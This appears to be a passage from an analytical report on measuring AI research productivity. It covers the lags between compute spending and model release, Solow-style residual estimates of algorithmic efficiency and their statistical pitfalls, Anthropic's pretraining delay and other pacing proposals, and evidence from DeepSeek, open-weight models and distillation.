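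| Staff at leading laboratories | 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI | 2- to 3-fold a year | Possibly |
| Coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers | No comparable figure | Doubling about every month in 2026 | No, too late |

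## How long spending takes to appear in released models

Comparing inputs with capability gains requires an assumption about the delay between them. Money spent on a new data centre can take one to three years to affect a released model, while renting chips that are already running can support an experiment the same day. An analyst who pairs each year's gains with the wrong year's spending may find a rise in research productivity that never happened, or miss a real one.

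### From an order for chips to a released model

A developer that needs more chips than it can rent immediately has to order them in advance. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. It expected more than a gigawatt of computing capacity from the deal to come into use during 2026, two to 14 months after the agreement.

New chips also need buildings and power. In June 2024, the developer Crusoe broke ground on a data centre in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. The first racks of Nvidia chips arrived a year later, and by late July 2025 OpenAI was using them for early training work while construction continued on the rest of the site.

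xAI was much faster in Memphis. By its own account, it took 122 days to set up Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips that came online around the start of September 2024. It saved time by using an existing factory and running gas turbines, since the local utility did not approve a large grid supply until November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that xAI needed only 19 days to get from delivery of the hardware to the first training, a step that he said normally takes a year.

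Experiments can start long before the cluster is ready. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and members of the team said they had begun work about two years earlier, when they knew a large new cluster was coming. While they waited, they tested possible changes in smaller runs on older chips, so GPT-4.5 depended on hardware from at least two rounds of spending.

Pretraining usually takes a few months. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in under two months on 2,048 chips, and xAI finished pretraining Grok 3 in early January 2025, about four months after Colossus came online. Post-training can be much shorter. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about eight days (198 hours) on 512 chips, though the largest developers now spend far more on this stage.

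Testing adds weeks to months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Amodei said at the US Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. xAI released Grok 3 about six weeks after pretraining ended.

Grok 3 came out less than ten months after work on its data centre began. A model trained at Abilene on the same schedule as Grok 3 would have appeared about a year and a half after groundbreaking. Both figures would be higher if they included the time spent planning the site and ordering the chips.

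### What a wrong lag does to the accounts

The surge in chip purchases in 2023 shows how much the assumed lag matters. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold that year and 2.5-fold a year afterwards. For earlier years, the ten-year average of 3.8-fold will do. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards. A simple measure of productivity is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in purchases:

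points per tenfold increase = yearly gain in points / log₁₀(yearly growth in purchases)

The table applies the faster pace to the whole of 2024.

| Assumed lag | 2023 gains | 2024 gains | 2025 gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| One year | 14.3 | 19.9 | 39.0 |
| Two years | 14.3 | 26.7 | 19.9 |
| Three years | 14.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

With no lag between spending and release, productivity appears to rise 3.6-fold between 2023 and 2024. With a one-year lag, it appears to rise only 1.4-fold, because the surge in purchases then coincides with the faster gains. If the true lag is two years, productivity rises 1.9-fold, so assuming no lag would exaggerate the rise and assuming a one-year lag would miss most of it.

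In this example, capability rose at the same pace in 2024 and 2025, but productivity doubles between those years assuming a one-year lag and falls by a quarter assuming a two-year lag. The table illustrates the problem but does not estimate productivity, because industry-wide purchases only roughly approximate the compute that one laboratory's researchers can use.

The lag depends on the kind of spending. OpenAI mostly rents chips and pays as it uses them, so the lag is shorter for its compute spending than for the capital spending of its cloud suppliers. The 2023 surge could have contributed to the break in April 2024 only if many of the new chips went into existing data centres and were soon running experiments, because chips that waited for new buildings would have come into use too late.

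### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

A company may train several models of similar size and then one that is much larger. Economists call inputs that grow in steps like this "lumpy". A sudden purchase can look like a lasting change of pace in a trend line. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, may be an example.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's chart that Mythos Preview scored about 161 on the company's capability index, compared with about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. A gain of eight points had previously taken about six months. Anthropic also fitted trend lines that change slope at a chosen model. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6, the next release, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3, but this second estimate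 depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

The jump was also smaller for the field than for Anthropic. Todd cites outside estimates that put Mythos Preview on the existing trend when its score is converted to Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic had been behind on that scale, so it may have just caught up.

Todd considers this one of the two most plausible explanations, along with an unusually large increase in training compute that brought later gains forward. The arithmetic allows for the second. At the old pace, Anthropic would have gained about 2.6 points in two months, which leaves 5.4 to explain. In the earlier worked example, a 12-fold increase in effective compute added 8.3 points. If Mythos Preview used five times as much training compute as its predecessor, the extra gain would be

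8.3 × log 5 / log 12 ≈ 5.4 points

The evidence is too rough to support such a close match, because the factor of five comes from the model's price and the two indices have different scales. Still, the match shows that a larger training run could have produced the whole jump without any change in the pace of research.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, speculated that Anthropic had used around 10²⁷ FLOP, based on the company's overall compute supply. That would have been typical of the industry's largest runs, which were on course to reach about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by March 2026, but it could still have been a large increase for Anthropic.

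Anthropic later said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes Greenblatt's figure look high but doesn't rule it out. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the models below this limit included some that had advanced the frontier, but he did not name them. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov points out that Mythos Preview and the closely related Fable models could be exceptions. He uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5, about four times his revised guess for the Opus 4 models.

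The plausible range is therefore from below 10²⁶ to about 10²⁷ FLOP. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to 7.7 points, nearly as much as the entire jump. Until Anthropic publishes a compute figure, growth accounting can attribute almost all of the jump to either compute or better methods.

Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that human researchers had made the advances without significant help from AI. It withheld the details, which it called "research-sensitive". Without those details, it is unclear whether the researchers found a better method, made a much larger run possible, or both.

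Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, fell back onto the older trend. This is some indirect evidence that Mythos Preview's jump came from its larger size, although the jump may instead have come from a new method that arrived too late in Opus 4.7's development to benefit it.

If the jump had only brought later gains forward, progress should have slowed afterwards, but no slowdown had appeared after seven months. Anthropic's best released score rose from 169.9 in June to 179.4 in November, or about 23 points a year, compared with 15.7 before the jump. Anthropic may have revised the index between those months, and further increases in compute may have contributed.

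### Models that companies use before releasing them

Researchers usually date a model by its release, but its developer may have been using it for months by then. Anthropic probably used Mythos Preview internally for some time before announcing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra had the top score on Epoch AI's index in September.

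A constant delay between internal use and release moves a trend line later without changing its slope, but a changing delay alters the slope. Suppose a company releases a model in March 2023, seven months after training it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and has cut the delay to two months by March 2025. The public sees 29 months of internal progress in 24 months, so progress looks 21% faster than it was. If the delay grows instead, progress looks slower than it was. An acceleration inside a company may also not show up in public scores until later.

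Anthropic's scores for unreleased models suggest that the gap between its best unreleased and released models widened in late 2026. In August its best unreleased model was 1.2 points ahead of Fable 5.1, which came out that month. By November the gap was 6.9 points. Over those three months the best unreleased score rose by 10.5 points, more than twice the 4.8-point rise in the best released score.

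Three unreleased models are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic chose which ones to disclose. It may also have tested them at a different stage of development from the models it released. At the rate Anthropic's released models have improved since June, the 6.9-point lead equals three to four months of progress. A chart of released models would therefore date the latest gains several months too late, enough to match some of them with the wrong year's compute.

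### Anthropic's six-week delay

The time between an input and its effect also determines how much a pause achieves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws to slow development of the most capable models and describes steps Anthropic had already taken, including delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

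Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects it to have much less effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. The group's model gives a median postponement of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

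The estimate assumes that all other research and development continues. During the six weeks, Anthropic's staff can still run experiments, improve their training methods and do more reinforcement learning on existing models. They can apply what they learn when pretraining starts, so the delayed model may be better than it would have been without the delay.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make a similar case about OpenAI's suggested limits on pretraining loss. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. Developers would also accumulate methods they could not yet use, so progress could catch up quickly once a limit ended. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan shares part of this concern because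 a cap on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning.

A reader who gives more weight to pretraining should expect a longer postponement. If dangerous capabilities depended entirely on the delayed run, they would arrive the full six weeks late. The postponement could also be even shorter than the model predicts. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Nesov suspects that the strongest unreleased Claude model is newly pretrained and that the delayed run is for a larger one, of perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

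Measures that slow research itself have larger effects in the group's forecasts. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that keeping this promise would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the full automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model independently in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even these effects are limited, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

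The AI Futures Project favours restricting compute for research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) illustrate their proposal with a company that devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year.

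## Estimates of what remains after compute is subtracted

After matching capability gains with the compute behind them, an analyst can subtract compute's contribution and see how much is left. Economists have made the same calculation for national economies since the 1950s, and the problems they ran into also affect the estimates for AI.

### Solow's method

In 1957 the American economist Robert Solow published what became the standard version. He treated a country's output as depending on capital, labour and a third term, A, which stands for anything that raises output without more of the other two. The growth of A is the residual:

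growth of A = growth of output − (capital share × growth of capital) − (labour share × growth of labour)

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers. They serve as weights, which are needed because 1% more capital and 1% more labour raise output by different amounts. In a competitive market, an input's share of income shows how much output responds to it, so Solow could take the weights from published statistics. He found that US output per hour of work roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949, and that extra capital explained only about an eighth of the increase.

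*Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870* (Abramovitz, 1956) had reached a similar result a year earlier. Output per person had roughly quadrupled since the 1870s, while combined labour and capital per person had risen only 14%, so the productivity of those inputs must have risen by about 250%. Abramovitz called this result "some sort of measure of our ignorance about the causes of economic growth", because economists knew little about why productivity rises.

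The size of the residual depended on the weights given to labour and capital. Abramovitz had weighted them by their incomes in the 1920s. With weights from the 1870s, inputs per person rose 44% and productivity rose 175%.

He also thought that the usual statistics missed some inputs. They counted buildings and machines as capital but left out spending on education, health and research, so the effects of that spending were counted as productivity. A larger economy might also get more out of each worker and machine because of its size. Both problems have close parallels in AI, since training compute doesn't include spending on data, and some methods save more compute in larger runs.

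To apply Solow's method to AI, analysts rearrange the accounting rule:

growth of efficiency = (slope of the index / k) − growth of compute

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, so it plays the same role as income shares in Solow's method. No market or government statistic measures k, so analysts have to estimate it, usually from the same models whose progress they want to explain. Much of the disagreement comes from this step.

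### Two ways to estimate the residual

One approach, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls "lines on a graph," doesn't use k. The analyst picks a level of capability, finds models that reached it with less and less training compute, and measures how fast the required compute fell.

Ho and colleagues checked their main result by measuring how quickly the compute needed for a given level of capability fell. They divided their capability scale, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart, into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. In each band, they kept the first model to reach it and each later model that used less compute than any before it. In the ten bands with enough models to fit a line, the compute requirement fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of 10.

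With so few models in each band, the timing of two releases can produce an implausible rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

The other approach is to fit an equation that relates capability to both compute and time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, using their loss on standard collections of text. They began with a known relationship between loss, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

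loss = c₁ / N^α + c₂ / D^β

They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and token more effective at a constant yearly rate. In their preferred version of the equation, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the estimates from many versions gave a halving time of 7.5 months, or about a threefold reduction a year. On a logarithmic scale, growth in compute accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute.

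This estimate covers only pretraining and ends before the first reasoning models, but figures from that period are still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for its statement that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year.

Ho and colleagues replaced loss with their capability index, which let them include newer models. In their main method, the three Llama generations, with four models each, gave an average k of 0.168. At that value, b, the quality of the training recipe, rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier. Dividing by k converts this rise into an efficiency gain:

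efficiency gain = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times a year

Because k is in the exponent, small differences in it greatly change the estimated efficiency gain. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a 4-fold efficiency gain per year, while the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12 and 20-fold. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but could not find a strong reason to exclude it.

They also estimated k and the yearly gain together, with an ordinary least-squares regression on all the models with known compute:

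C = k log F + b(Y − Y₀)

Y is a model's release date and Y₀ is the earliest date in the data. In this equation b is a rate, the number of points that capability rises each year with compute held fixed. Suppose one model uses F₁ of compute and another, released a year later, matches it with F₂. Then

k log F₁ = k log F₂ + b

F₁ / F₂ = e^(b/k)

The regression gave a b of 0.37, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.46. The resulting efficiency gain was about 20-fold a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. These figures imply a k of about 0.12, close to the Llama 3.1 value.

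Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a larger dataset and allowed for differences between companies. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, none of them reasoning models, on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Their equation was

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

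The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the score to its shortfall from 100%. The period effect represents progress shared by all developers, and the remainder is specific to each model. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, shared progress raised scores as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so this is equivalent to compute growing roughly 3.4-fold a year.

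### A residual measured in working time

Output can also be measured without benchmarks. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured how much time AI models saved people at work. He randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 language models or to work without AI. Their tasks were typical of their profession, such as revising a financial report or analysing a statistical test, and took about 26 minutes on average. Experts in the field graded the work. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable answer and double that for a high grade, so they had a reason not to rush.

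People with newer models finished faster. Each additional year in the model's release date reduced the logarithm of task time by 0.083, or about 8%. Merali then ran a second regression with training compute in place of the release date. Tenfold more compute reduced the logarithm of task time by 0.0608. Compute had grown about 6.1-fold a year among the models he used, so its contribution was

0.0608 × log₁₀(6.1) ≈ 0.048 a year

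Subtracting compute's contribution of 0.048 from the total gain of 0.083 leaves 0.035, which Merali calls "effectively the Solow residual of AI production". This is about 42% of the gain, though his abstract gives 44%. By his estimate of compute's effect, a 3.8-fold increase in compute would have produced the same saving. That figure is similar to several of the benchmark estimates.

The similarity may be a coincidence, because the effect of compute has a p-value of about 0.31. Its standard error is therefore nearly as large as the effect, so compute's true contribution could be anything from zero to more than the whole gain. The second regression also leaves out the release date. Models with more compute tend to be newer, so part of the estimated effect of compute may come from better methods, in which case the true residual is larger.

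Time saved is also an incomplete measure of what the models can do. The best models working alone earned average grades above 6 out of 7 on the analytical tasks. People using AI averaged about 4.3 regardless of which model they used, partly because they made the best models' answers worse. The experiment therefore barely measures improvements in the quality of the models' own work.

Anson Ho reviewed most of the benchmark-based studies in early 2026. His best guess was that efficiency grows about tenfold a year once all training compute is counted, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He found it reassuring that different methods all gave growth of several times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also did much better on a knowledge test than the company's earlier GPT-3, which used similar training compute, and this also suggests growth of two- to fivefold a year. Ho admits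 that his exact figure might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Output measured | Efficiency gain a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%, recalculated with later data) |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Capability index | 6 times | 1 to 50 across Llama generations |
| Ho and colleagues, least squares | Capability index | 20 times | 7 to 40 (95%) |
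| Ho and colleagues, lines on a graph | Capability index | 10 times | 2 to 400 across bands |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, 2022 to 2025 | About 3.4 times, converted from 7.5 over 20 months | Not calculated |
| Merali | Time saved at work | About 3.8 times, converted from the residual | Not calculated, very wide |
| Anson Ho's best guess | All of the above kinds of progress in training | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

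Tadepalli (2026) says in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of efficiency growth differ by an order of magnitude between sources. This disagreement is the largest source of uncertainty in his model of self-sustaining acceleration.

### Compute and time rise together

The least-squares regression works only if the data can separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. Suppose that training compute grew exactly fourfold every year. The natural logarithm of F would rise by 1.39 a year, and the regression would become

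yearly rise in capability = 1.39k + b

The fit depends only on the sum on the right, so a high k with a low b would match the data exactly as well as a low k with a high b. Ho and colleagues measured a rise of 0.55 units a year in the capability of the best models. The table shows how differently that trend can be divided.

| Value of k | Yearly gain at fixed compute, b | Efficiency gain a year |
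|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.38 | 25 times |
| 0.168 | 0.32 | 6.6 times |
| 0.22 | 0.25 | 3 times |

These values of k all come from the same paper. It obtained 0.22 by fitting a single line to every model with a compute estimate, regardless of date, and used that value to calculate an efficiency gain of only 2.7 times a year at the capability frontier. The paper warns that this k is probably too high, because later models have both more compute and better methods. Taking k from model families avoids this problem, but an estimate for the whole industry then depends on 12 models from one company.

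Real data include some models that break the pattern, such as small models released recently. These models make it possible to separate the effects of compute and time in a regression. But a company that trains a small model in 2025 may differ from one that trains a large model in the same year, and those differences can bias the estimate.

### Whitfill's objection

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) turns this concern into a formal argument against the 2024 study. The study's equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. In reality, the quality of methods differs between laboratories, and a laboratory can test its own in small experiments before deciding how much compute or data to use. Its choice may therefore depend on how good its methods are, which the analyst cannot observe.

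The resulting error could go either way. If companies with the best methods also use the most data, a regression overstates the value of data and understates progress in methods. If companies with weaker methods use more data to keep up, the regression understates the value of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

Whitfill tested the size of the effect by simulating results with the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. He set true progress in the use of data at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

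He also found evidence that the real estimates are too high. In the 2024 study,

rate of progress in data efficiency = β_year / β

where β measures how strongly loss falls with more data, and β_year measures how strongly it falls over time with data held fixed. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method the same put β at about 0.37. The 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04. If the experimental value is right and β_year is unchanged, the study overstated the rate of progress by a factor of about nine.

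This factor applies to the growth rate, which is a logarithm. Applied to compute efficiency as a whole, it would turn growth of threefold a year into

3^(1/9) ≈ 1.13

or 13% a year. Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Whitfill describes the factor of nine as a first-pass estimate, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its dataset. Growth of 13% a year is also hard to reconcile with results from individual models. DeepSeek-V3 outscored GPT-4 two years later with about a sixth of the compute, a gain of at least 2.4-fold a year. DeepSeek is an unusually efficient developer, so this comparison probably exaggerates average progress, but 2.4-fold is so far above 13% that the right correction could be much smaller than ninefold.

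Mertens and colleagues partly address the objection by including developer effects. They found that DeepSeek's models used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and that Microsoft's used it 60 times as efficiently. But a fixed effect describes a company's average over the period, so it cannot account for a method the company discovers halfway through. Among models from the same developer, one at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, even after adjustment for release period. If developers choose how much compute to give each model after seeing how well its method works, the bias remains.

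Whitfill suggests running experiments that randomly assign compute or methods, or finding an outside event that changed how much compute laboratories had without changing their methods. He and Anson Ho have since argued for experiments, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

### Missing compute and targeted benchmarks

Errors in the compute figures cause errors in the residual. Leaving out the compute used for reinforcement learning makes efficiency appear to grow faster, and Anson Ho notes that none of the published estimates fully covers post-training.

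Overestimating compute makes the remainder look smaller. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which seems to contradict Kaplan's claim that algorithmic progress dominates. They compare Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5 and assume that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times as much as the largest known training run in Epoch AI's data. Their figures for large proprietary models come from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates of model size.

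In their decomposition, GPT-4.5's extra compute raised the log-odds of its score by 2.9, more than the total improvement of 2.5. A remainder of −1.3 specific to the two models offsets much of that increase, which would mean GPT-4.5 was strangely inefficient. If GPT-4.5 used no more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute's contribution falls to 2.2 and the remainder shrinks to −0.6. Compute would still be the largest factor, as it was when the researchers left out the doubtful models, but efficiency would account for more of the gain.

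The measure of output can also be misleading if developers train for particular tests. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on hard mathematics problems and found shared progress worth 11 times as much compute, compared with 7.5 on MMLU-Pro. They suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. An analyst who used only the mathematics problems would conclude that general efficiency had grown faster than one who used MMLU-Pro would.

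To test for targeting directly, Ho and colleagues split recent benchmarks by whether a leading laboratory had ever published its own score on them, then estimated every model's capability from each group separately. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that laboratories report, equal to about two months of progress at the pace since April 2024. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, so the difference was not statistically significant. On this evidence, deliberate targeting seems to be a smaller problem than uncertainty about k. Both groups could still overstate progress on ordinary work, because both consist of benchmarks.

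### Whether the residual itself sped up

All of these figures are averages over several years. They can help show how much of past progress came from efficiency, but explaining the faster gains since 2024 requires separate estimates for the years before and after 2024. The rise in published best estimates, from 3x a year in 2024 to 6x in 2025 and 10x in 2026, is not evidence of acceleration, because each estimate uses different data and covers a different part of training.

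The 2024 study tested for a change of pace by allowing efficiency to grow at different rates before and after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Growth was faster after every cutoff, by a large margin for 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, and slightly for the others. The study found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but its method could easily have missed a smaller one. Its data end in 2023, before the break in question.

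Mertens and colleagues' data extend past the break and show no speed-up. Relative to the first period, shared progress had raised the log-odds by 0.70 in October 2023 to June 2024 and by 0.69 in the next period. Taken literally, these estimates mean that shared efficiency stopped improving in mid-2024. However, the uncertainty is large enough to allow for further gains, and the sample excludes reasoning models, where such gains are most likely. The result still suggests that any acceleration in efficiency did not come from industry-wide progress in non-reasoning models.

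The direct comparisons by Ho and colleagues give mixed evidence of acceleration. In the two highest capability bands, which the best models began to reach around September 2024, the compute requirement fell only twofold a year. In some lower bands it had fallen more than a hundred times as fast. But when they grouped models by training compute instead, those trained with around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP improved by 1.2 units a year, compared with about 0.3 for those near 10²⁴. Only recent models have used so much compute, so this looks like acceleration, although it is based on just three models.

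On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the capability record rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. If compute grew fourfold a year throughout, efficiency growth would have risen from about 2-fold to 15-fold a year with a k of 0.168, or from 1.2-fold to 5.7-fold with a k of 0.22. This rough calculation does not confirm that research became more productive, because assuming steady compute growth attributes the whole acceleration to efficiency. Anson Ho's interval of 2 to 50, the best current guess, includes both 2 and 15, so it is too wide to distinguish the slower pace from the faster one. He thinks efficiency growth may have sped up in recent years, but is unsure how fast it was before post-training became important.

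Abramovitz faced the same difficulty when he asked whether American growth was slowing. He knew that official figures overstated growth as work such as baking and sewing moved from homes to businesses, because only the businesses' output counted. A steady error would not have affected his comparison between periods, but he could not tell from the data whether the move had been faster in some decades than in others. For AI, the unmeasured compute used in reinforcement learning grew fastest just after the break, so the residual could have sped up even if researchers were no more productive than before.

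## What low-cost models and fixed-hardware contests show

Training compute has risen so steadily that its effect is hard to separate statistically from that of better methods. Models that come close to the best ones with much less compute are exceptions to this trend, so they should show how much progress better methods can bring without more compute. Training contests with fixed hardware and a fixed target allow a cleaner comparison, but only for very small models.

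### DeepSeek's $6 million training run

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and reported that training it had cost about $6 million. Pretraining took under two months on 2,048 chips, or at most about 2.9 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to

2,048 × 60 × 24 × $2 ≈ $5.9 million

A month later DeepSeek released R1, which added reinforcement learning to V3 and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%.

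The $6 million covered training one model, but not the experiments that led to it, the researchers' salaries or the later work on R1. Amodei cites reports in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He guesses that the largest US AI companies had only two to three times as many.

Figures from other Chinese companies also suggest that a training run is a small part of what a company spends on research compute. At the ratios Denain and Wu found for MiniMax and Z.ai, a $6 million run would imply a research compute budget of $27 million to $49 million. Still, both companies' total budgets were a small fraction of OpenAI's.

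Amodei argued that V3 fit the existing cost trend. He compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained seven to ten months earlier for "a few $10M's". He guessed that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost roughly a quarter as much. V3 was weaker than Sonnet, by what he estimated was a factor of two in compute, so it should have cost about an eighth as much. At $6 million, V3 would have beaten the trend only if Sonnet had cost more than $48 million.

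Without the factor of two, the threshold drops to $24 million, and Sonnet may well have cost more than that. Both factors are guesses by Amodei, who heads a rival company, in an essay that argued for keeping chips from China. *How far behind is open-source AI?* provides some independent support for the time gap, reporting that V3 matched a score Claude 3 Opus had reached 9.8 months earlier. If Amodei is right about the trend, V3 is evidence that efficiency was growing quickly, but not that its growth had sped up.

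R1's apparent compute saving is larger, but it came far too quickly to represent the normal pace of research. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and o1 may have used ten times as much. R1 came out four months after o1-preview, and a tenfold saving every four months would compound to a thousandfold a year. DeepSeek was reproducing a result that OpenAI had already demonstrated, when RL budgets were still small enough that several companies could afford to match each other.

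### Small models and open-weight models since then

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, also used roughly equal training compute. Epoch AI used other GPT models without reasoning training to relate compute to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. It then applied that relationship to this pair to get its rate of two- to fivefold a year. Over five years, that rate compounds to about 30- to 3,000-fold.

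However, the two models match only in training compute. The newer model reasons before it answers, which uses more compute per answer. By 2025 OpenAI also had much larger models whose outputs it could have used as training data.

In 2026 the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, stayed close to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding the first public closed model to reach each open model's score. On 3 December the open-weight leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

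| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

These gaps depend on which dates Raschka compares. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's customers could use the model from 23 October. That was 12 days before its weights came out, and counting from then would shorten its gap to 52 days. But companies with closed models may have reached the same scores privately well before release, which would lengthen every gap.

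The gap also depends on the skill. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity was six to seven months behind.

The gaps at release have not grown steadily since 2024, even though the leaders sped up, so whatever made the leaders faster must have reached some of their followers within months. If the faster gains had depended on compute that only the richest companies could buy, the followers should have fallen further behind, unless they could benefit from that compute without buying it.

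Interconnects' *Kimi K3* says Moonshot competes with OpenAI and Anthropic with "far, far fewer resources", and attributes the success of its Kimi K3 model to scaling up known methods. But Moonshot also developed a new way of connecting a model's layers that matched the usual design with 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. That is a compute multiplier of 1.25, close to the small ones that Amodei says leading companies find regularly.

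K3.1 Pro is a weaker example of getting more capability from less compute, because part of its improvement came from additional compute. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model shares a base with the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 and differs mainly in using substantially more compute for reinforcement learning.

### Compute and research borrowed from other companies

Followers can also benefit from compute that somebody else paid for. Suppose one company uses 100 units of compute on a large model, and another uses 5 on a small model that learns from the large one's answers and becomes nearly as good. In growth accounting, this counts as a 20-fold rise in efficiency, although the small model depended on all 105 units.

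Epoch AI illustrates the effect with Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The table gives percentage scores on AIME, MATH (another set of competition problems) and GPQA (a test of graduate-level science).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
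| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

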